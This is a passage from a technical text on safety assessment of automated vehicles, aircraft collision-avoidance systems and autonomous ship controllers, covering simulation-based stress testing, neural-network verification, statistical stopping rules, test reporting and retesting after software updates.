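These labels are only a starting point. Steimle and colleagues argue that the assessor needs to know the exact configuration, because two simulators of the same type may contain different models. A vehicle model that treats each axle as a single wheel may be enough for gentle straight-line braking, but a swerve may need a model with all four wheels. Engineers still commonly compare simulated and measured curves by eye, which provides little objective evidence and is impractical when there are many tests.

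Under the European Commission's 2022 text, approval tests may combine simulation, track tests and road tests, but the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. The track tests cover lane keeping, collision avoidance and cut-ins, and the road tests cover responses to junctions and traffic rules. The cut-in tests must vary the distance and speeds and include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions.

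For the cut-in, the assessor could start by using the 2,016 simulated combinations of gap, sideways speed and grip to find the boundary between safe and unsafe cases. A hardware-in-the-loop test would then show whether the on-board computer adds a delay. Track runs just inside the boundary, some of them in low sun, would expose a slow camera. A few random runs well away from the boundary would check whether the simulator has misplaced it. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider it an open research question how best to choose physical tests on a fixed budget, and suggest comparing choices guided by earlier results with random ones.

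## Testing aircraft and ship controllers

Engineers have tested aircraft collision-avoidance software in simulated encounters since the 1980s. This is in some ways easier than testing an ADS because most encounters involve only two aircraft, the software chooses from a short list of instructions, and radar records show how other traffic behaves. Ship controllers meet a wider variety of traffic, but the rules at sea determine which ship must give way.

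### Simulated encounters for ACAS X

Large airliners carry a system that detects an impending mid-air collision and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. The established system, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, the ACAS X family, looks up its advice in a table. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how an optimiser fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of collision. For each combination of relative altitude, climb rates, time left and previous advice, the optimiser calculates the expected penalty for every instruction, with a large penalty for a collision and small ones for alerting the crew or reversing earlier advice. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

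To test such a system on realistic encounters, researchers extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States and fitted two linked probability models to them. One generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and the other their changes in speed, climb and turn from moment to moment. The models preserve the relationships between these quantities; for example, higher aircraft tend to fly faster. If both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, the software generates their paths jointly, because a controller's instructions affect both.

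The usual measure of safety is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically (about 150 and 30 metres). The system's risk ratio is

P(near miss with the system) / P(near miss without it).

Earlier modelling estimated that TCAS cuts risk to about 1/8 of its level without the system if one aircraft carries it, and to 1/62 if both do and their pilots follow its instructions. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports comparisons between TCAS and ACAS X on several sets of encounters. Near misses were 17% less likely with ACAS X in the largest set, of 75 million encounters, and 54% less likely in a set of 100,000. An assessor who saw only the 54% figure would get too favourable an impression of ACAS X, so anyone reporting a risk reduction has to say which encounters it was measured on.

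During development, the ACAS Xa team supplemented simulation with 279 scripted encounters in flight, which it used to correct and validate the simulator. Nine months of airline-type operations then revealed further problems with the alerts and the tracking of other aircraft.

### Adaptive stress testing

A risk ratio gives little information about how the remaining near misses happen. Lee and colleagues, members of the ACAS X validation team, looked for them with adaptive stress testing. A search program controls the random part of the simulation, here the pilots' manoeuvres, and searches for the most likely sequence that ends in a near miss. Likelihood matters because a collision is nearly always possible if another pilot or driver does something extreme at the last moment. A guided search that scores sequences only by how close the vehicles come to each other may return many such cases.

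The search tries to maximise

G = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + E,

where xₜ stands for the manoeuvres at step t, sₜ for the situation at that step and p for their probability density in the traffic model. E is a fixed reward if the run ends in a near miss. Otherwise it is −d, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft, so the search can tell whether it is getting warmer.

Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. Suppose one near miss requires a single pilot manoeuvre with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and another requires three manoeuvres with a chance of 1 in 10 each. The total is −9.2 for the first and −6.9 for the second, so the search ranks the second higher, as it is ten times as likely.

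The team had the ACAS X prototype only as a compiled program that did not reveal its internal state. The search therefore worked through the simulator's random seeds, numbers that determine every random draw. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same encounter. An algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search builds up these lists as follows:

1. It resets the encounter to its starting position.
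2. At each step, it tries a new seed if it has so far tried fewer than kN^α at that point, where N is the number of visits. With the published settings (k = 0.5, α = 0.85), this allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
3. Otherwise it reuses the seed x with the highest value of Q(x) + c√(log N / N(x)). Q(x) is the average result after choosing that seed, N(x) is how often the search has chosen it, and c sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely tried.
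4. When it reaches a sequence that is new to the tree, it adds the sequence and completes the encounter with random seeds.
5. It updates the averages, keeps the best encounter found so far and starts again.

The search found near misses in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 repetitions for each starting position. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling found none. The 18% is not a failure rate for real use, because the search was guided toward near misses and the starting positions were already likely to lead to one.

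In one near miss, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found near misses in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, a coordination fault gave all three aircraft the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The systems exchange messages in pairs so that two aircraft do not both climb, but three aircraft can all receive contradictory messages. The developers already knew of this problem, which is good evidence that the search finds real faults.

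The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators on the same seeds and rewarded the search for finding paths that led to a near miss with ACAS X but not with TCAS. It found 28 such paths, from 10 of the 2,700 starting positions. With the roles reversed, it found 39 paths from 22 positions. After an ADS update, an assessor could use the same arrangement to look for cut-ins that lead to a collision under the new software but not under the old.

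The simulated sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots always obeyed the collision avoidance system after a fixed delay. Real crews do not always obey, and in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed the air traffic controller, whose instructions conflicted with those of their onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS. A search could not find that accident in a simulator whose pilots always comply.

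### Proving a property for every input

The table for ACAS Xu took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and returns a score for each of five instructions: "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects the instruction with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (2017) points out that even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot rule out a wrong answer between the tested inputs.

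Formal verification can rule out wrong advice from the networks for a stated region of inputs. The networks consist of units that output max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and z otherwise. Suppose a toy network has one input, a distance r between 1 and 2 kilometres, and one unit, h = max(0, r − 1.5). The score for "clear of conflict" is 3 − h, the score for a turn is 1 + h, and the network advises whichever has the lower score. Two cases are enough to prove that it advises the turn at all of the infinitely many distances in this range. Up to 1.5 kilometres, h is 0, so the scores are 3 and 1. Beyond that, h is at most 0.5, so the score for "clear of conflict" is at least 2.5 and the score for the turn is at most 1.5.

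A real ACAS Xu network has 300 such units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the Reluplex software can discard most of them without examining each one. In just under eight hours, Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. While checking a different property, it found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. It ran out of time on a few others. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and although it checked the accumulated error, its proofs were not fully guaranteed to be correct.

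Such a proof covers one decision, but the system makes a new decision every second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole sequence of decisions. They divided all possible near misses into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for earlier positions from which the networks' advice would lead to a near miss. If a chain of these positions reached back beyond the system's range of about 18.5 kilometres, the networks had failed to prevent a near miss.

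The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the networks' commands, and another aircraft flying straight at constant speed. It still found near misses, usually within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the networks turned it back. This is consistent with the Reluplex proof, because a network can command a turn every time and still command the wrong one. The result also shows a weakness in the risk ratio. A system that prevents many collisions but causes a few will have a good ratio, so the ratio alone does not show that the system causes collisions.

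Some of these cases would have been hard to find by random testing. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same assumptions. A batch contained an average of 17 near misses when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one in every 14 batches, when their relative altitude was changing.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a restricted version of the system. In this version, the software rounds each situation to a grid before passing it to the networks, and the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof checks the separation only once a second, but two fast aircraft meeting head-on can pass through the near-miss zone in less than half a second. An earlier analysis, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), gave some guarantees for the full loop but no complete proof. All these results concern early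 prototype networks, not the table in ACAS Xa.

The method has since moved on to much larger networks. The annual competition for verification software, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, included these problems:

| Network | What the software had to prove or refute | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
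| Quadrotor controller | The controlled aircraft is stable within a given region | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Single decisions, including the example above | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | The estimated distance to a vehicle matches the requested one | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | Small changes to pixels do not change the label | 138 million | About 150,000 |

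The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem. The larger network sizes need more caution, because a network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any entrant proved its properties. The problem that tests a controller's behaviour in a closed loop is closest to what an assessor wants, and it has by far the smallest network in the table.

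For an ADS, stating the property to be proved is the harder problem. An engineer can write "directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed, but nobody can write down the set of all images that show a car cutting in. One workaround is the image generator in the table, which turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. A proof covers every picture the generator can produce from the chosen ranges of those numbers, but not every picture a camera might take.

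The assessor also has to trust the verification software. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one set of problems contains hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools. Two researchers built the second-placed tool in two months with an AI coding assistant. For a safety case, agreement between independently written tools would be better evidence than a proof from one tool.

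### Testing ships against the collision regulations

The international collision regulations (COLREGs) set out what ships must do when they meet. Two power-driven ships meeting head-on must both turn to starboard (right). If their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must give way, and that other ship should normally hold its course and speed. A tester can therefore fail a controller that turns the wrong way, even if it keeps a safe distance.

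To automate this judgment, the tester has to make the rules precise. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, eventually or never happen. Such a formula can also give a score for how comfortably a run satisfied the rule or how badly it broke it. The score for "A and B" is the lower of the scores for A and B. The score for "always A" is A's lowest score over time, and the score for "eventually A" is its highest.

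Suppose a tester requires the ship that must give way to turn at least 30 degrees to starboard within a minute and to stay at least 500 metres from the other ship. Dividing each margin by its threshold makes degrees and metres comparable:

| Speed of the other ship | Turn within a minute | Closest distance | Score for the turn | Score for the distance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 45° | 800 m | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
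| 8 m/s | 36° | 600 m | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 m/s | 33° | 450 m | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 (fails) |

Software can then choose the scenarios by searching for the lowest score. In this invented example, after the first two runs, the software would try a faster ship, and the third run finds a violation. Lee and colleagues describe established tools that minimise such scores with general optimisation methods. The weakness of this approach is that testers must choose the thresholds themselves. The regulations require early and substantial action but do not specify 30 degrees or 500 metres, so a different tester could pass the third run by requiring only 400 metres.

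*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports a simpler test, with fixed types of encounter and a success rate instead of a graded score. The controller, which had learned by trial and error in simulation, met another ship head-on, crossing from starboard and crossing from port, in 100 slightly different versions of each. It behaved correctly in all 300. By the formula used earlier for miles without a fatal crash, 100 successes for each type show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3% in encounters like those tested. The paper gives no guarantee for more complex situations. A natural next test would be an encounter in which the ship must turn to starboard for one vessel and hold its course for another.

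Krasowski and Althoff build compliance with the regulations into the ship's controller. Before each decision, their software works out which actions satisfy the formal rules, given the possible movements of other ships, and the learned controller can choose only from those. Assessors therefore don't need to test whether the controller prefers a forbidden action. They would still have to test the assumptions about other ships' movements and whether the formal rules capture what the regulations mean.

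### Current aviation and maritime rules

Aviation has an established procedure for approving a collision-avoidance table. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, publish the required performance, the tests and the decision logic. The American aviation authority and its European counterpart, EASA, then issue the orders that manufacturers must follow. Katz and colleagues conclude that systems with neural networks will need new approval processes. EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, and the European rules on machine learning were still proposals at the end of that year.

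The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships, in May 2026. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes the code as voluntary and goal-based, meaning that it sets safety objectives more than particular technical solutions. *The MASS Code* (Ramidi) gives 1 July 2026 as the start of the code's first operational phase. *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (The News International, 2026) reports that a binding framework should follow by 2032. Until then, the code itself cannot require shipowners to pass any scenario test.

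Classification societies, which inspect ships and set technical standards for them, do much of the practical assessment. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a project to leave the bridge of a large ore carrier empty in low-risk conditions such as open ocean, which is in effect a narrow ODD. The American society ABS will evaluate the concept's safety but is also one of the four partners developing it. Early involvement can reveal hazards while they are cheap to fix. However, Fisher and colleagues define certification as a decision by an independent body, so by that definition someone outside the project should judge the finished system.

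### How the three fields compare

| | Road vehicles | Aircraft | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic model | Several models, fitted to recordings from particular places | Models from national radar data, many of them public | Staged encounters in the 2021 study |
| Rules of conduct | Traffic law, plus an undefined "competent and careful" driver | The systems coordinate their instructions, which take priority over the controller's | Written duties to give way or hold course, with few numbers |
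| Assessor's access | Depends on the law and the developer | Published decision logic; runnable prototypes for the validation team | Depends on the project |

Shared traffic models are the most useful practice road regulators could copy from aviation. Two assessors who draw encounters from the same model can compare their results directly, whereas two driving simulators may produce different results because their simulated drivers differ. But errors in a shared model affect everyone who uses it, and the model needs updating as traffic changes. For some new types of aircraft, researchers have too little data and must rely on expert judgment.

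The aviation rules of conduct are harder to transfer to roads. Two equipped aircraft can agree by radio that one will climb and the other will not, but an ADS cannot do this with a human driver who cuts in. The COLREGs are a closer model because they also apply to ships with human crews. They show that written priorities make automatic scoring possible, but someone still has to choose the numbers used in the scoring.

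The access that Lee and colleagues had to ACAS X is easier to copy. They did not need its source code, only a program they could run inside a simulator they controlled. The simulator let them restart an encounter, set the random seed, and read the likelihood, the closest distance and whether a near miss had occurred. An ADS developer could give an assessor the same controls over the software that drives the vehicle, instead of only the high-level model at level 3 of the IEEE 7001 draft.

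## Deciding when the evidence is enough and reporting it

An assessor can always run one more cut-in scenario, so someone has to decide when to stop. If the safety case claims a failure rate, the assessor can use statistics to calculate how many runs are needed to support it. The assessor still has to judge whether that rate is low enough and whether the runs resemble the traffic the vehicle will meet.

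### The rule of three

Suppose the ADS fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, an assessor who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. The rule is Kalra and Paddock's formula for miles without a fatal crash, solved for the failure rate instead of the distance.

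Whether a 0.1% failure rate is low enough depends on how often cut-ins occur. The highD recordings from German motorways contain roughly one for every 13 kilometres of driving. At that frequency, a 0.1% failure rate would mean a collision about every 8,300 miles, while American drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles. To show that cut-ins alone cause no more crashes than that, the assessor would need about 190,000 runs without a collision. The comparison is rough because it uses data from two countries, but 3,000 runs are clearly too few.

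A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.74, so the assessor needs roughly 4,750 runs for the same 0.1% bound. The assessor has to choose before testing between 3,000 runs with no failures allowed and 4,750 runs with one allowed. Planning 3,000 runs and extending the test to 4,750 only after a failure gives the ADS two chances to pass. An ADS with a true failure rate of 0.1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

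### Why a hand-picked suite gives no rate

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the quantity the assessor wants as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from those the vehicle will meet in its ODD. The rule of three bounds this probability only if the tester draws the test runs the same way.

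Suppose an ADS hits every white lorry that cuts in under low sun, and these make up 1% of real cut-ins. If engineers write 3,000 cases that all involve dark cars at midday, every run will pass, and the formula will give a bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. A random sample of 3,000 real cut-ins would contain about 30 of the dangerous ones. Engineers also can't count repeats as new evidence if the software behaves identically each time. Running 300 cases ten times each then provides only 300 independent runs, so the bound is 1% rather than 0.1%.

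A tester who has chosen the scenarios can still obtain a rate by weighting each group by its share of traffic. Suppose that 90% of cut-ins have gaps over 30 metres, 9% have gaps of 15 to 30 metres and 1% have shorter gaps, and that the ADS passes 1,000 random runs in each group. The bound is 0.3% within each group. For all cut-ins together it is 0.27%, because the worst case that fits the results puts all the failures in the commonest group. The same 3,000 runs drawn from traffic would have given 0.1% overall but included only about 30 short gaps. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses a similar conversion, based on how many times per hour of driving the system meets each scenario. (Importance sampling, explained in "Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur", applies the weights run by run.)

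If the runs are simulated, the bound applies to the simulator. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking whether simulated and real failure rates agree. In their invented example, near misses occur in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. The check is much weaker for rare events, because even 500 road scenarios without a collision would only put an upper bound of 0.6% on the collision rate.

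A search for failures needs a different stopping rule, because its failure count does not show how often failures occur. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes stopping when recent runs add little coverage, reveal almost no new kinds of failure and leave only a narrow uncertainty interval. One indicator may not be enough. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) describes a search that checked two indicators every 250 runs of a three-parameter cut-in scenario and stopped after 2,750 runs. One of the indicators had passed its threshold several times while the search was still inadequate.

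Even a thorough search for faults may improve safety only a little. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults improves safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

### How companies decide

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in China, Sweden, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, for about an hour each. Six of the companies had more than 10,000 employees. The interviewees described several grounds for ending a test or releasing a system:

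| Ground for stopping | How companies use it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Compare results with requirements written before the tests | Whether the requirements cover the real dangers |
| Performance and coverage figures | Continue testing if the figures are too low | Which figures are high enough |
| Mileage | Release in stages, each with a mileage target | How many miles show that a system is mature |
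| Benchmarks | Treat certification scenarios as a minimum and human crash statistics as a higher standard | How to compare companies that publish little |
| Engineering experience | Decide cases in which the boundary is unclear | Whether another expert would agree |
| Time and money | Limit the number of tests | Whether the system is safe |

Running out of money is a legitimate reason to stop testing but not to approve the system.

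The researchers identified 13 difficulties with choosing scenarios, matching the test system to the deployed one, carrying out the tests, and making the final decision. One interviewee said that driving models can behave differently after engineers compress them to fit the vehicle's computer. Another described occasional critical failures that nobody can reproduce. The interviewees knew of no generally effective solution to that problem or to the lack of agreed acceptance criteria. An assessor using the rule of three should still count a failure that nobody can reproduce, because an intermittent fault can also cause a crash on the road.

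Seven of the nine interviewees came through the researchers' own contacts, none worked in the United States, and nobody inspected the companies' records. The study is good evidence that these practices and difficulties exist, but not good evidence of how common they are.

Waymo has published a more structured procedure. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a software release, including collision tests against a reference driver, predicted crash rates, and how often new scenarios with high injury potential still appear. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, then weighs the results together. It can also approve a release with limits on mileage, places or weather. Limiting mileage is sensible because it reduces the harm if the predicted crash rate is wrong. But the paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders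 cannot tell how strict they are. Waymo (2025) also acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to make the case for deployment.

### Is there a common basis for judging tests?

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is more fundamental than missing targets, because nobody has a sound technical basis for comparing test methods and many methods give wrong verdicts.

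A test produces a false rejection when no system could pass it. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 simulated accidents produced by one search tool, which attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles. Tests can also lead to false acceptance if even a careless system would pass. For example, suppose two vehicles approach a merge at the same speed and can collide only when both are within 5 metres of the merge point. If one is more than 10 metres closer to the merge point than the other, they will not collide even if the tested vehicle ignores the other one.

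Li and colleagues also question two assumptions that let testers do fewer runs. They call an ADS "rational" if passing a hard case means it also passes easier ones, and "determinate" if passing a whole manoeuvre means it also passes when the test starts partway through. They tested eight openly available driving systems in simulation, and five were not rational. None was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. For example, when Baidu's Apollo braked from 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop if the run started at that speed than if it had just slowed from 30.

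These results are a serious problem for methods that test mainly near the limit of what a careful driver can handle, such as the Japanese association's. In some lane changes, merges and junction crossings, systems failed situations easier than ones they had passed in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases. The percentages may not apply to commercial robotaxis, but they are another reason to include easy cases, and they also support varying the starting point.

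The conclusion that strong guarantees are currently impossible holds only for very low failure rates. The rule of three works even if the ADS is not rational or determinate and could fail anywhere, as long as the tester samples from traffic and the software stays the same. Testers can therefore show that the failure rate is below 0.1% per cut-in. Showing the reliability that Li and colleagues consider necessary, around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, would take 300 million failure-free hours, which no test programme can supply for each new version.

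They also go too far in trying to avoid false rejection. They would not count a collision against the ADS if another driver unexpectedly ran a stop sign. But a careful driver can sometimes avoid such a collision, and comparing the ADS with a reference driver would show whether it should have avoided it.

Assessors have a common basis for estimating failure rates and a partial one for judging individual collisions. They still lack agreed thresholds, and designing more consistent systems, as Li and colleagues propose, would not provide them.

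### What the report must contain

Someone who doubts a verdict needs enough detail to repeat the tests and then change them. This invented report covers the cut-in:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ADS has an avoidable collision in no more than 0.1% of motorway cut-ins within the ranges below |
| Software version | ADS 4.2.1 with its standard settings; simulator 7.3 |
| Scenario source | Cut-ins from motorway recordings; the assessor drew the values after the developer had fixed the software version |
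| Parameter ranges | Gap 5–60 m at the lane marking; other car 14–24 m/s forwards and 0.5–3 m/s sideways; braking limit 3–8 m/s²; 2% of recorded cut-ins fell outside these ranges |
| Traffic model | Values drawn with the frequencies in the recordings; the other car holds its speed; a driver 15 m behind reacts to braking |
| Start of each run | ADS at a steady 25 m/s for 10 s before the other car moves |
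| Pass criterion | No collision that the anticipating driver in UN Regulation No. 157 would have avoided |
| Stopping rule | 4,750 valid runs, at most one failure; fixed in advance |
| Failures | One: 13 m gap, wet road (5 m/s²), other car at 15 m/s forwards and 1 m/s sideways; impact at 3.2 m/s |
| Excluded runs | 12, replaced by new draws; the simulator stopped before the other car moved |
| Result | Claim supported with 95% confidence, in simulation only |

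The entry for excluded runs can change the conclusion. If the ADS software caused those 12 stoppages and a sceptical reader counts them all as failures, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.43%. The assessor should therefore keep the logs of excluded runs and give a reason for each exclusion.

The report should also include the random seeds. Another assessor can rerun the test with the same seeds to check the calculations, and with new seeds to find out whether the result was luck. The report should give the causes of the failures as well as their number, because many may be copies of each other. Li and colleagues cite a test in which only four of 52 accident scenarios were distinct, and the rest repeated them with irrelevant differences.

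### Retesting after an update

Strictly, a software update resets the count of clean runs to zero, because the earlier runs tested different software. An assessor who cannot repeat everything at once can work in this order:

1. Repeat the cases that the old version failed, to check the repair.
2. Repeat the cases it passed by the smallest margin. On a dry road, the 12-metre cut-in (1.75 metres to spare) comes before the 40-metre one (29.75 metres).
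3. Repeat the tests of every function that uses the changed component. New camera software affects braking for cut-ins even if the braking code is the same.
4. Draw a new random sample large enough to support the claimed failure rate.

*Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the margins by which tests passed before an update predict failures after it. The researchers simulated cruise control and lane keeping in seven vehicle models. The 224 tests took 59 hours, and all passed before the updates. Each of five updates then made between 7 and 46 tests fail. Running the tests with the smallest earlier margins first revealed a failure after 3 tests on average, compared with 5.3 in random order. The method did worse than random order after an update that halved the following distance, probably because the update changed the quantity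 that the margins measured.

Leaving tests out was riskier than reordering them. For each road scenario, the researchers could test only the vehicle with the smallest earlier margin and assume that the others would give the same result. This saved about three hours, but after one update it missed 17 of the 25 failing tests. The updates were deliberately severe (one limited cruise control to 10% of its braking force), so ordinary updates may cause fewer failures, and those may be harder to find. For an approval decision, earlier margins are useful for ordering the tests but don't justify omitting any.

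Events in service add new cases to the set. The tester first replays the event with the old software, because a reconstruction that does not reproduce the failure is probably wrong. The tester then varies the details that did not cause the failure. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows why the cause matters more than the symptom. In one case, the tested vehicle collided with another road user whose route crossed its own. A language model given only the type of failure wrote a variant in which the vehicle ran a red light instead. When the model was also given a description of the cause, the share of variants that clearly kept that cause rose by 6.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. With borderline cases included, the rise was 10.6 points and statistically significant. People still had to review the results.

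A current investigation shows why fixing the software for one event is not enough evidence. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA is reviewing whether a software update fixed a defect that could make Waymo vehicles pass stopped school buses after first slowing or stopping. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The number of incidents does not show that the update had no effect, since it also depends on how many buses the vehicles met, and NHTSA has yet to determine the causes. Useful tests would vary how long the bus waits, which of its lights and stop arms are visible, and what the surrounding traffic does. They would also include parked buses with no signals on, to reveal needless stopping.

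### Tuning to the test

A developer who sees the same tests before every release will tend to improve the ADS on those tests, even without meaning to cheat. The ADS will then score better on familiar cases than on new cases of equal difficulty. Suppose an ADS has no failures in 500 published cut-ins and six in 500 unseen ones drawn from the same traffic. If it were equally good at both, the chance of all six falling in the unseen set would be 1 in 64.

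*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) made this kind of comparison on 100 pairs of simulated routes. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate averaged 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones. The success rate of one planner, PlanT 2.0, fell from 85% to 58% even though the simulator gave it the exact positions of all objects. A rule-based driver adapted to the new scenarios succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, so most of them were solvable.

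The drop reflects both tuning and a real difficulty in handling new objects. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) provides a further clue, because the planner performed much worse when its developers left the validation town out of its training data. An assessor who wants to detect tuning should draw unseen cases from the same distribution as the known ones. Testing with new kinds of object instead shows how the ADS copes with things its developer did not foresee.

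Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid developers to train on their scenarios, but they have published them, so the rule depends on trust. An assessor can avoid this reliance on trust by drawing the cases after the software version is final, as in the sample report. The report should let others repeat the tests, which they can't do while the cases are secret, but the secrecy only has to last until the decision. The assessor can then publish the cases and seeds, move them to the set for retesting, and draw new ones for the next version.
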